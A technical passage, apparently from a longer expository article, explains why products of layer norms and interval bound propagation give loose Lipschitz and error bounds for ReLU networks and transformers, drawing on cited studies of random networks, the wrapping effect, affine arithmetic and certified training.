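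The gap grows quickly with depth. In a 12-layer network that alternates these two layers, the product bound is $10^{12}$ and the true constant is still 1. If each surrogate layer is off by 0.01, the telescoping bound on the output error is 0.66, because the true downstream constants alternate between 1 and 10. Replacing those constants with products of norms raises the bound to about 1.1 billion.

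### What the product leaves out

The slopes of a ReLU network at an input $x$ form a matrix, the Jacobian:

$$J(x) = W_L\, D_{L-1}(x)\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1.$$

Each $D_k(x)$ is diagonal, with a 1 for every neuron active at $x$ and a 0 for every neuron ReLU has switched off. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm of $J(x)$ over all inputs where the slopes exist. The product bound follows because each $D_k$ has norm at most 1 and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms.

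Replacing each $D_k$ by the number 1 ignores which neurons are active and which combinations of active neurons an input can produce. Replacing the norm of the product with the product of the norms ignores how well the directions one matrix stretches line up with those the next one stretches. In the diagonal example, the overestimate comes entirely from ignoring this alignment.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways the product bound becomes loose, with small networks constructed to isolate each one.

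### Inactive neurons and biases

Their simplest network has one neuron per layer:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

The product bound is one million. But $y$ is never negative, so the input to the second ReLU is never positive. Therefore $z$ is 0 for every $x$, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

In this network anyone can see that the second neuron is dead. It's harder when the answer depends on the rest of the network. A second construction by Kuang and colleagues contains a neuron that responds only while an earlier value $y$ lies in a certain window. With a window from 5 to 6, it is

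$$z = 10^6\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 5)\big).$$

The slope is minus one million inside the window and 0 outside it. Which slope matters depends on whether the earlier layers can ever produce a value between 5 and 6, and the norms of the matrices contain no information about that.

Biases affect how much the product bound overstates the amplification, even when every neuron is active for some input. For a single layer with a generic square weight matrix, Kuang and colleagues prove that the bound is exact, because some input puts all the neurons at their steepest slope at once. This no longer holds when a second matrix combines the neurons. Suppose 100 hidden neurons each receive the same number $x$ with weight 1, and the output adds 50 of them and subtracts the other 50. Both weight matrices have norm 10, so the product bound is 100. If all the biases are equal, the neurons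 cancel and the output is always 0. If the added neurons have bias $-1$ and the subtracted ones have bias 1, only the subtracted ones are active when $x$ is between $-1$ and 1, where the slope is $-50$.

The two networks differ only in their biases, so any sound bound that ignores biases must be at least 50 for both, even though the true constant of one is 0. Kuang and colleagues estimate that ignoring biases can inflate the bound by a factor proportional to the width at every layer, which makes the overestimate exponential in depth.

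### Rescaling and ill-conditioned layers

For a positive number $\alpha$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, but it generally changes the operator norms. Kuang and colleagues use this to show that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound. So the product bound can differ greatly between two sets of weights that compute the same function.

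This freedom can also make the bound smaller. In the diagonal example, rescaling the two hidden neurons turns both matrices into the identity and reduces the bound from 100 to 1. The reduction is smaller in trained networks. For a classifier of handwritten digits with three weight matrices, Kuang and colleagues searched for the best scale for each hidden neuron and lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94. A semidefinite method reached 17.88 but took about nine times as long.

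Rescaling neurons can't fix every mismatch between layers. A matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value, measures how unevenly it stretches different directions. Kuang and colleagues consider a stack of linear square layers that together compute the identity, so the true constant is 1. The layers other than $W_k$ must together undo $W_k$, so the product of their norms is at least $\|W_k^{-1}\|$. The product bound is therefore at least $\|W_k\|\,\|W_k^{-1}\|$, which is the condition number of $W_k$. The bound equals 1 only if every layer stretches all directions equally.

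The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, for instance, has norm 1.62 and condition number 2.62. Following it with its inverse returns the input unchanged, but the product bound for the pair of layers is 2.62. Rescaling the two coordinates between the layers lowers this bound to 2.41 at best. Without rescaling, ten such pairs in a row have a product bound of about 15,000.

### The true constants of random networks

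Random networks suggest that these examples are not contrived and that layers in real networks usually do not line up. Training starts from random networks, and mathematicians can work out how their true Lipschitz constants grow.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with one output and independent Gaussian weights. They scale the weights so that a layer preserves the squared length of its input on average. A wide square matrix with this scaling has an operator norm of about 2.8, so every additional layer multiplies the product bound by about 2.8. The true constant hardly grows. With all biases zero, $d$ input coordinates and $L$ hidden layers, it is with high probability

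$$\text{between } c\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)} \text{ and } C\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$$

in the Euclidean norm, for fixed constants $c$ and $C$, as long as the network is wide enough for its depth. When $L$ goes from 10 to 100, the square root rises by about 30%. The product bound rises by a factor of about $10^{40}$.

Multiplying layer norms overstates the amplification because a direction that one random layer stretches by 2.8 is usually a typical direction for the next. The next matrix stretches it by about 1.4, and ReLU then removes roughly half of its squared length, which cancels the stretch. Because there are many possible inputs and directions, the worst case is somewhat worse than the typical one, but only by the slowly growing logarithm.

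For nonzero biases, Dirksen and colleagues prove a less exact result. If the biases come from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, the constant is at most of order $\sqrt{d}\,(\sqrt{L} + \sqrt{\ln N})$, where $N$ is the width. Their earlier upper bound for such networks grew exponentially with depth. The new proof needs slightly stricter assumptions about the biases, but it shows that, for the networks it covers, the exponential growth was an artifact of the earlier proof.

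Training could make the layers align better than random ones do, since it adjusts them all together. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained networks to future work, so these rates don't give the size of a particular trained model's constant.

### Averaging the norms of partial products

A proof can use some of the interaction between layers at little extra cost. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, start from the fact that ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value. In terms of the Jacobian, $D_k = \tfrac12(I + Z_k)$, where $Z_k$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1$ and $-1$. Such a matrix only flips signs, so its norm is 1. For three layers, multiplying out gives

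$$W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1 = \tfrac14\big(W_3W_2W_1 + W_3Z_2W_2W_1 + W_3W_2Z_1W_1 + W_3Z_2W_2Z_1W_1\big).$$

The first term contains no sign flips, so we can take the norm of the whole product $W_3W_2W_1$. In the other terms we have to separate the norms wherever a $Z_k$ stands. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

$$\tfrac14\big(\|W_3W_2W_1\| + \|W_3\|\,\|W_2W_1\| + \|W_3W_2\|\,\|W_1\| + \|W_3\|\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\big).$$

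Every term is at most the product bound, so the average is too. For $L$ layers there are $2^{L-1}$ terms, one for each way of cutting the chain into blocks. A recursion can add them up from the norms of the $L(L+1)/2$ possible blocks because the terms share many factors.

Combettes and Pesquet computed their bound for 1,000 small three-layer networks with random Gaussian weights. On average, it was 67% of the product of the layer norms. They also computed the largest norm over all patterns of active neurons, including patterns that no input can produce, which averaged 45% of the product. This calculation is infeasible for networks of normal size because the number of patterns doubles with each added neuron. The Lipschitz constant is much easier to compute when no weights are negative, because it is then $\|W_L \cdots W_1\|$.

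The averaged bound can improve on the product bound by at most a factor of 2 for each layer after the first, because one of its terms is always the full product of norms, with weight $1/2^{L-1}$. If the layer norms are typically above 2, it still grows exponentially with depth. In the alternating stack of 12 diagonal layers, it is about $6 \times 10^8$, which is far below the product bound of $10^{12}$ but useless for a network whose true constant is 1. For the random networks above, with norms near 2.8, it must grow by a factor of at least about 1.4 per layer.

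Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, tested such bounds on networks whose true constants they could calculate. One family approximates the function $x^2$ by adding up sawtooth-shaped functions:

| Hidden layers | True constant | Product bound | Average over partial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 33 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 2,049 | 66 |

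Pintore and Després also propose a sharper bound for the max norm and for the norm that sums absolute values. Within each term, it replaces the entries of every block with their absolute values, multiplies the blocks together, and only then takes a norm. This bound gave the exact constant for every network in the table. When they wrote the same sawtooth function with different weights, the bound grew linearly with depth. On another family of networks, which approximate the product of two numbers, it grew exponentially like the other bounds.

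### How large the overestimate gets

Nobody knows the true Lipschitz constant of most trained networks, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compares the product bound with the steepest slope found at a finite set of data points. The true constant can't be smaller than that slope, so it lies between the slope and the product bound. A large gap between the two doesn't show how loose the product bound is, because the network may be steeper at inputs outside the data. Kuang and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2019 in which the product bound was too large by factors from about 100 to more than $10^{20}$.

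In experiments with low-rank surrogates, Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2021, *Decomposable-Net*) found that the real amplification was much smaller than the product of the later layers' norms.

The product bound can depend as much on how the proof represents a network as on the network itself. Pintore and Després trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, using max-pooling steps that keep the largest of several neighboring values. For one network, the product bound was 1.8 million if the proof split each maximum into a chain of pairwise maxima, and 2,172 if it treated the maximum as one step. For a larger network with two max-pooling layers, the bounds were 8.6 billion and 13,480.

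#### The transformers with enforced bounds

The most extreme figures come from Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. Since standard attention has no finite global constant, they first changed the architecture. They removed the normalization layers, rescaled attention, and replaced each skip connection with a weighted average of the block's input and output. With that average, a block whose constant is 1 no longer doubles the bound. They also capped the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. Their larger models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token of internet text:

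| Cap on weight norms | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 0.7 billion | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 2.8 billion | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (standard baseline) | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The bound of $10^{264}$ is calculated in two passes through the network. The first uses the weight norms to bound how large the activations can become in each layer, and the second combines the Lipschitz constants of the blocks. The constant for attention grows with the square of the activation bound, so any overestimate from the first pass is squared in the second. Spread evenly over the model's 24 residual connections, $10^{264}$ is a factor of $10^{11}$ at each.

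This bound is vacuous as a guarantee. Under it, a rounding error of $10^{-7}$ in the first layer could become $10^{257}$ at the output, so we can't even rule out that ordinary rounding changes the model's answer.

The bound is also very weak evidence that the model is sensitive. Newhouse and colleagues say that it may be loose, and point out that the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. This is good evidence that the first pass overestimates activations on ordinary text. It doesn't show how steep the function is, because a function with small values can still change abruptly, and the batch covers a tiny fraction of possible inputs. The experiment doesn't measure the true constant, which could be many orders of magnitude below $10^{264}$.

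The low accuracy of the first model is easy to misread too. It doesn't show that a language model with a true Lipschitz constant below 10 has to be bad at predicting text. The training method could only reach models for which the calculated bound was small, and there may be better models that are just as insensitive but have larger weight norms. So the drop to 21.2% is the price of having this particular certificate. (The comparison with the third model is also not quite fair, because that model trained on four times as many tokens.)

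Keeping the bound low seems to hurt performance much less at a smaller scale. A three-block, character-level transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. It also had a lower loss than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may not be carefully tuned.

### Training against the product bound

Ordinary training does little to limit the product of the norms, so the product can become large even when the task doesn't require it. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to about 45% accuracy. The product bound was 7,618.8 for the one with ordinary training and 15.2 for the one with capped norms. The capped network also kept more of its accuracy when an attacker altered the images, so its real sensitivity was probably lower too. In the digit networks of Pintore and Després, a strong penalty on large weights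 reduced one product bound from 2,172 to 156, while accuracy fell from 97–98% to 95–97%.

Kuang and colleagues argue that the product bound is a good constraint to use in training. Their goal is to get the lowest possible loss while guaranteeing that the Lipschitz constant stays below a chosen limit. The bound only needs to be tight for some good networks, because training can search for those networks. Many researchers consider the product bound too crude for this task and use architectures whose guarantees come from semidefinite conditions.

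One reason to expect such networks to exist is that a large network usually has many weight settings that compute nearly the same function, so training can often lower the product bound without raising the loss much. In the linear stack that computes the identity, the smallest possible product bound is exactly 1, the true constant.

Their method adds the product bound, times a penalty weight, to the training loss. Every 200 steps, it raises the penalty weight if the bound is above the limit and lowers it if the bound is below. They also replace ReLU with a pair of outputs, $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. As $x$ changes, this pair moves around a circle at constant speed, so the neuron never goes flat. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because

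$$w\sin(x+b) = (w\sin b)\cos x + (w\cos b)\sin x,$$

which turns the bias into two weights that the norm can take into account. Finally, each neuron gets a trainable scale, which lets training find a good rescaling by itself.

On handwritten digits, they compared this with four semidefinite-based architectures at ten limits from 10 to 100. Their method had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest limits. At a limit of 100, the best semidefinite-based architecture had 2.5 times as much loss. At the three strictest limits, up to 16.7, the semidefinite-based Convex Potential Layers did better.

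Much of this result comes from the new activation. When Kuang and colleagues used the same penalty with ordinary ReLU, the loss at a limit of 10 was more than ten times that of Convex Potential Layers. At limits of about 60 and above, though, even the ReLU version had a slightly lower loss than the best semidefinite-based architecture.

In a second experiment, networks with a Lipschitz limit of 1 compressed and reconstructed images. The new method's error on the training images was 12–24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other constrained networks did about as well as principal component analysis or worse.

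These results strongly suggest that the product bound has some use in training. However, the networks had only three layers of weights, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of depth. In the digit experiment, test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit, so the differences in training loss mattered little in practice.

More importantly for surrogates, none of this tightens the bound for a network already trained without the constraint. Rescaling its neurons leaves the function unchanged, but it lowered the bound by only 18% in the digit classifier. Retraining with a penalty can lower the bound much further, but it produces a different network, which can't simply be studied in place of the original.

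The back-to-front version of the telescoping bound needs only the Lipschitz constants of the surrogate's later layers, but training can't make these small if the surrogate's layers must closely imitate original layers with large constants. Suppose an original layer sends two inputs in its region that are 1 apart to outputs that are 10 apart. A surrogate layer with a layer error of 0.01 must send them to outputs at least 9.98 apart, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 9.98. This lower bound holds even if the original's next layer cancels the stretch completely.

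## Interval boxes and the wrapping effect

The product bound describes each layer by a single number, whereas interval bound propagation tracks a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and it accounts for biases and inactive neurons, which the product bound ignores. It also helps with the region premise, because its boxes contain every state the network can reach. But the boxes are often far too wide, and the excess tends to grow exponentially with depth.

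### Pushing a box through a layer

A box has a center $c$ and a vector $r$ of radii, so that coordinate $i$ lies between $c_i - r_i$ and $c_i + r_i$. A linear layer $x \mapsto Wx + b$ usually turns the box into a slanted shape. The smallest box around that shape has

$$\text{center } Wc + b \quad\text{and}\quad \text{radius } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. Input $j$ can move output $i$ by up to $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$ in either direction, and in the worst case all these movements add up. For ReLU, which never decreases when its input increases, one just applies it to the lower and upper limits.

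If the matrix is again $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1, the input box has center $(1,0)$ and radii $(1,1)$. Multiplying by the matrix leaves the center at $(1,0)$ and changes the radii to $(2,1)$, so the limits are $-1$ to 3 and $-1$ to 1. After ReLU they are 0 to 3 and 0 to 1. These limits are exact for each coordinate, but the box also contains points that no input in the original box produces, such as $(3,0)$. The first output is 3 only when $x_2 = 1$, and then the second output is 1.

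A surrogate's layer error makes the box wider. Suppose the surrogate's layer $k$ differs from the original by at most $\delta_k in every coordinate, and a box contains both networks' states before that layer. Pushing the box through the original layer and adding $\delta_k$ to every radius gives a box that contains both states afterwards. With $\delta_k = 0.1$, the limits in the example become $-0.1$ to 3.1 and $-0.1$ to 1.1. If the first box contains the whole input region and every box lies inside the region $X_k$ for the next layer, the region premise holds.

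The final box gives a poor bound on the end-to-end error, though. Both outputs lie in it, so they differ by at most its width, but most of that width may come from different inputs having different outputs. It would be there even if the surrogate were perfect. It's better to put a box around the difference between the two networks' states for the same input. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so radii that satisfy

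$$r_k = |W_k|\,r_{k-1} + \delta_k \mathbf{1}, \qquad r_0 = 0,$$

are large enough, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. This is the recursion behind the telescoping bound with a separate limit for each coordinate. An error made in layer $k$ reaches the output multiplied by $|W_L| \cdots |W_{k+1}|$, and this product of absolute values is what grows too fast.

### A square that turns without growing

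This problem was known before interval methods were applied to neural networks. Validated solvers for differential equations compute sets that provably contain every solution, and in 1965 Ramon Moore noticed that these sets could grow much faster than the solutions spread apart. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, describe Moore's classical example, $u_1' = u_2$ and $u_2' = -u_1$, whose solutions circle around the origin. A small square of starting points rotates without changing its shape or size. But the solver stores a box with sides parallel to the axes, so after each time step it has to enclose the tilted square in a larger box. The next step starts from every point in that larger box, including corners that no solution from the original square reaches.

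This is the wrapping effect. For a rotation by 45 degrees, every entry of the matrix is $1/\sqrt2$ or $-1/\sqrt2$, so each row of $|W|$ adds up to $\sqrt2$ and each rotation makes the sides of the box $\sqrt2$ times longer. Eight rotations return the square to itself, but the sides of the computed box are then 16 times too long. A linear network with these eight layers computes the identity, but the box method turns an error bound of 0.01 in each input coordinate into a bound of 0.16 at the output.

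Taking smaller steps makes the growth worse. Turning by a small angle $h$ lengthens the sides by a factor of $\cos h + \sin h$. A full turn in four steps causes no growth, a full turn in eight steps lengthens the sides by a factor of 16, and as the number of steps increases, the factor approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$. This is a problem for solvers because smaller steps normally give a more accurate solution.

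Numerical analysts responded by changing the shape of the sets. Rudolf Lohner moved the coordinate system with the solutions so that the box could rotate with them, and Arnold Neumaier used ellipsoids. Lohner analyzed the effect again in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect* (2001).

### Wrapping and dependency

Interval arithmetic also overestimates because of the dependency problem. If $x$ lies between 1 and 2, the rule for subtraction puts $x - x$ between $-1$ and 1, because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated numbers. Neher and colleagues give the example $x/(1+x)$ on the same interval. Its true range is $1/2$ to $2/3$, but interval arithmetic gives $1/3$ to 1. Rewriting it as $1 - 1/(1+x)$, where $x$ occurs only once, gives the exact range.

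Such rewriting does not help with a single rotation. Each coordinate of the result contains each input only once, so its limits are already exact. The excess comes entirely from enclosing a tilted square in an upright box.

Wrapping in one layer can cause what looks like a dependency problem in the next. Suppose $x$ ranges over an interval of length 1, one layer copies it into two neurons, and the next subtracts one copy from the other. After the first layer, the states form a diagonal line segment, but the box around them is a square. The second layer then gives an interval from $-1$ to 1, although the network always outputs 0. Multiplying the two matrices before computing any box would give exactly 0, but the matrices generally can't be combined this way when there is a ReLU between the layers.

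### Ten random layers

Most rotations in high dimensions enlarge an interval box much more than rotating a square in the plane does. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) studied a linear network whose layers are random orthogonal matrices. These matrices preserve the length of every vector and are a common starting point for training.

Start with a box of radius 1 in each of $n$ coordinates. After one layer $U$, coordinate $i$ has radius

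$$R_i = |U_{i1}| + \cdots + |U_{in}|.$$

Each row of $U$ is a random vector of length 1. For large $n$ its entries behave almost like Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, whose average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. Adding up $n$ of them gives

$$R_i \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}.$$

The sum also varies little from row to row, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 however wide the layer is. The paper gives a larger variance, but the argument holds as long as the variance stays bounded. The new box is therefore almost a cube again, and the same argument applies to the next layer. After $k$ layers the computed radius is about $(2n/\pi)^{k/2}$.

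The true range hardly grows. The product of $k$ random orthogonal matrices is itself a random orthogonal matrix, so the smallest box around the true outputs has a radius of about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ at any depth. With 100 neurons per layer, this is about 8, while the computed radius after ten layers is about $10^9$.

The randomness matters, though the theorem's wording omits it, because reordering the coordinates is also an orthogonal map and doesn't make a box grow.

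Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describe the overestimate for any linear network. If every input coordinate has radius $\epsilon$, the smallest box around the outputs and the box computed layer by layer have radii

$$|W_L \cdots W_1|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1} \quad\text{and}\quad |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1}.$$

In the true radius, positive and negative contributions can cancel before one takes absolute values. In the computed radius they cannot.

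Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the true radius to the computed one the tightness. For two layers with independent Gaussian weights and $d$ neurons between them, it is about $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$, or 0.056 for 500 neurons. For $L$ layers at least 500 neurons wide, the tightness is at most $0.056^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$, so after ten layers the computed box is at least 1.8 million times as wide as the true one. Making the weights smaller doesn't help, because both radii shrink by the same factor. Putting a ReLU between two layers makes the tightness only $\sqrt2$ times larger. Mao and colleagues also saw tightness decline exponentially with depth in untrained convolutional ReLU networks.

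### Boxes compared with products of norms

The box computed layer by layer is never worse than the product bound in the max norm. In that norm, the operator norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, which is the same for $W$ and $|W|$. So if no radius is larger than $\rho$ before a linear layer, none is larger than $\|W\|_\infty\,\rho$ after it. ReLU can only shorten an interval, and a bias only shifts it. Therefore

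$$\text{largest output radius} \;\le\; \|W_L\|_\infty \cdots \|W_1\|_\infty \times \text{largest input radius}.$$

The boxes can be much better than this. For the twelve alternating diagonal layers in the last section, whose product bound was $10^{12}$, they give the exact answer, because a diagonal matrix stretches a box without tilting it. They also detect the dead neuron in the last section's network with one neuron per layer, and give the correct output of 0.

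The product bound can be tighter than the box bound if it uses Euclidean length. Every orthogonal matrix has Euclidean norm 1, so the product bound for orthogonal layers is 1 at any depth. A box of radius 1 in 100 dimensions fits inside a ball of radius 10, and ten orthogonal layers keep it there. No output coordinate can exceed 10, compared with a true limit of about 8 and a box bound of $10^9$. It therefore makes sense to compute both bounds for a given network and keep the smaller one.

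### Affine arithmetic, zonotopes and doubletons

Affine arithmetic avoids wrapping in linear layers by writing all the coordinates in terms of the same variables. A coordinate has the form

$$a_0 + a_1 t_1 + \cdots + a_m t_m,$$

where each $t_i$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The points described in this way form a zonotope. A linear layer just replaces the coefficients with new ones, and the result is exact. To get the limits of a coordinate, one adds up the absolute values of its coefficients, but the next layer uses the full formula and not these limits.

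In the example with the square, the coordinates start as $(t_1, t_2)$. After one rotation by 45 degrees they are $\big((t_1+t_2)/\sqrt2,\ (t_2-t_1)/\sqrt2\big)$, after two they are $(t_2, -t_1)$, and after eight they are $(t_1, t_2)$ again, so the sides haven't grown. Rump and Kashiwagi point out in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* that subtracting a quantity from itself also gives exactly zero, because the coefficients cancel.

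A surrogate's error at layer $k$ adds a new variable for each coordinate, with coefficient $\delta_k$. In a linear network, this error reaches the output multiplied by $|W_L \cdots W_{k+1}|$ instead of $|W_L| \cdots |W_{k+1}|$. For the ten orthogonal layers of width 100, an error of 0.01 per coordinate in the first layer adds about 0.08 to the bound on each output, compared with 1.3 million for boxes.

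Doubletons, which Krukowski and colleagues adapted from solvers for differential equations, separate the original uncertainty from the errors that build up later. A doubleton is the set of all points $x + Cr + Qq$, where $r$ and $q$ each range over a box. The term $Cr$ is a linear approximation of how the state depends on the input, and $Qq$ collects the errors in its own coordinate system. A linear layer multiplies $C$ and $Q$ by its matrix, which is again exact. Each new error goes into the box for $q$, so, unlike in affine arithmetic, the description doesn't get longer with every nonlinear step. Enclosing the errors in this box brings back some wrapping, but a good choice of $Q$ keeps it small.

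#### What each ReLU adds

If a neuron's input is always positive or always negative, ReLU is linear on the whole interval and both methods treat it exactly. If the input can have either sign, ReLU has a kink inside the interval $[l,u]$. One then has to approximate it with a straight line and add a new variable for the error. The smallest possible error comes from a line with slope $u/(u-l)$, and it is

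$$\frac{u\,|l|}{2(u-l)}.$$

For an input between $-1$ and 1, the line is $x/2 + 1/4$ and the error is 0.25. Halving the interval halves the error, and a smaller input region usually leaves fewer neurons with a kink inside their input interval. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that such neurons make up about 1% of the total for the networks and region sizes that researchers usually study.

The line with the smallest error isn't always the best choice. On the interval from $-1$ to 1, it gives outputs between $-0.5$ and 1, although ReLU never outputs a negative number. Krukowski and colleagues use a line with slope $1/4$, which has a larger error of 0.375 but gives outputs between $-0.25$ and 1. A plain box gives the exact limits 0 and 1 but loses the connection to the other neurons. Rump and Kashiwagi therefore store an ordinary interval next to each affine formula and use both, so the result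 is never worse than interval arithmetic. Without this, affine arithmetic can fail on simple problems. For a number $x$ between 1 and 3, its usual multiplication rule puts $x^2$ between $-1$ and 9, and because that range includes 0, it cannot compute $1/x^2$.

The ReLU errors pass through the later layers, where they can widen the input ranges of other neurons and so lead to larger errors. Affine arithmetic removes the exponential growth that comes purely from wrapping in linear layers, but it doesn't guarantee slow growth in a ReLU network.

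Affine arithmetic worked well in the experiments of Krukowski and colleagues. They took image classifiers and inputs close to a decision boundary, where predictions are most sensitive, and bounded how far the outputs could move when every pixel changed by a small amount. They also ran 1,000 random inputs from each region through the network to get a lower limit on that movement. On medium and large networks for handwritten digits, affine arithmetic came close to this lower limit, so its bounds could not be made much tighter. Interval bound propagation soon gave intervals of width 1 for the output probabilities, which rule nothing out because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. Doubletons gave nearly the same bounds as affine arithmetic, but the computation they require grows with the cube of the layer width and was already too much for a small convolutional network on color photos.

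### How the relaxation error grows with depth

Many verifiers replace each ReLU with a triangle and then solve a linear program. If a neuron's input $x$ lies in an interval $[l,u]$ that contains 0, its output $y$ may be any number that satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

The upper line is furthest from ReLU at $x = 0$, where the gap is $u|l|/(u-l)$. *The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the limits $l$ and $u$ come from interval bound propagation. If wrapping makes these limits ten times wider, the gap also grows tenfold.

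Papamichail and colleagues measured how far the relaxed outputs can be from the real ones by replacing every ReLU with its upper line, which turns the network into a linear function, and comparing this function with the original network. The largest difference over the input box is at least the difference at the origin, if the box contains the origin. It is at most the largest upper limit that interval bound propagation gives for the outputs, because both functions stay between 0 and that limit.

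They tested this on 30 random networks, the first with one hidden layer and each later network with one more than the last. Each layer had between 2 and 100 neurons, the weights and biases were random numbers between $-1$ and 1, and the input was a box of radius 0.025 in 100 dimensions. They report that the average difference grew exponentially with depth, in line with both bounds.

This is decent evidence of exponential growth in such networks, but it has some problems. Their theoretical argument assumes that every weight, multiplied by the slope of its neuron's upper line, has absolute value at least 1. The test networks don't satisfy this, because neither factor is ever above 1. Weights of this size also make the real outputs of a wide network grow quickly with depth, so some of the growth doesn't come from the relaxation. To adjust for this, Papamichail and colleagues divided the average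 difference by the upper bound, and the ratio still increased roughly linearly. But they averaged over 100,000 inputs from the much larger box of radius 1, where the relaxation isn't valid, a problem that doesn't affect the difference at the origin.

They also trained two small classifiers, one with a single hidden layer for handwritten digits and one with two hidden layers for pictures of clothing. The average difference grew linearly with the radius of the input box. When the radius reached half the pixel range, the linear function almost always chose a different class from the original network. These networks are too shallow to show how depth matters in trained models.

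(The paper uses "sound" and "complete" the opposite way from most of the literature. It also states that layer-by-layer boxes are the smallest possible, which the rotating square disproves, but its two bounds don't need this.)

### What interval analysis cannot prove

Switching to another network that computes the same function cannot always avoid the problem. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, even for some very simple tasks, no such network has accurate boxes.

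Their example has three points on a line. The network should give a negative output at $-2$, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2, and it should keep the right sign for every input less than 1 away from each point. The function $1 - |x|$ does this. As a ReLU network it is

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

For inputs between $-r$ and $r$, each ReLU lies between 0 and $r$, so interval analysis gives a lower bound of $1 - 2r$ on the output. The true minimum is $1 - r$. The output is therefore positive for every $r$ below 1, but interval analysis can prove this only for $r$ below $1/2$.

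No other ReLU network can reach every $r$ below 1. The output has to change sign exactly at $-1$ and at 1, so it must be 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network gives two inputs the same output, the computed range for some interval strictly between them also includes that output. The computed range therefore includes 0 for some interval inside $(-1,1)$, so the analysis can't show that the output is positive there.

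With only one hidden layer, the limits are much stricter. Suppose neighboring points are 2 apart, their labels alternate, and the network outputs exactly 1 or $-1$ at each point. For any radius $\alpha$ up to 1, interval analysis cannot prove that the output has the right sign within $\alpha$ of every point if there are at least $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, which is nine for $\alpha = 0.5$. Yet there is always a one-hidden-layer network whose output does have the right sign within $\alpha$ of every point.

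*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows that tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions. For any piecewise linear function of one variable that never decreases, some ReLU network represents it with exact interval boxes. Such a network does not always exist for convex functions, such as $|x|$. The triangle relaxation can be exact for both kinds. With two variables, even the triangle relaxation is inexact for every ReLU network that represents $\max(x,y)$, although the function's values at two corners of a box are enough to find its range there.

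These results concern exact analysis, but approximate analysis is always possible in principle. Baader and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem that, for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose computed range on each input box is within that tolerance of the function's true range. Some network therefore allows a proof for all $r$ up to 0.99 in the three-point example. But the width of the constructed networks goes to infinity as the tolerance goes to zero.

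The impossibility results and the 2020 theorem concern which networks exist, so they don't determine how wide the boxes are for a particular trained network. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting a trained network into one that interval analysis can handle is NP-hard in general.

### Training for tight boxes

Certified training changes the network itself. In its simplest form, one computes the output box for a small region around each training image, takes the worst outputs the box allows, and trains the network to classify even these correctly. Wide boxes increase the training loss, so training tightens them.

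Mao and colleagues show why this restricts the network. In a two-layer linear network, the boxes are exact only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden neurons have the same sign, so that nothing can cancel. If the combined matrix is $d \times d$ and has no zeros, only $2d - 1$ of its $d^2$ signs can be chosen freely. For $d = 100$, that is 199 out of 10,000.

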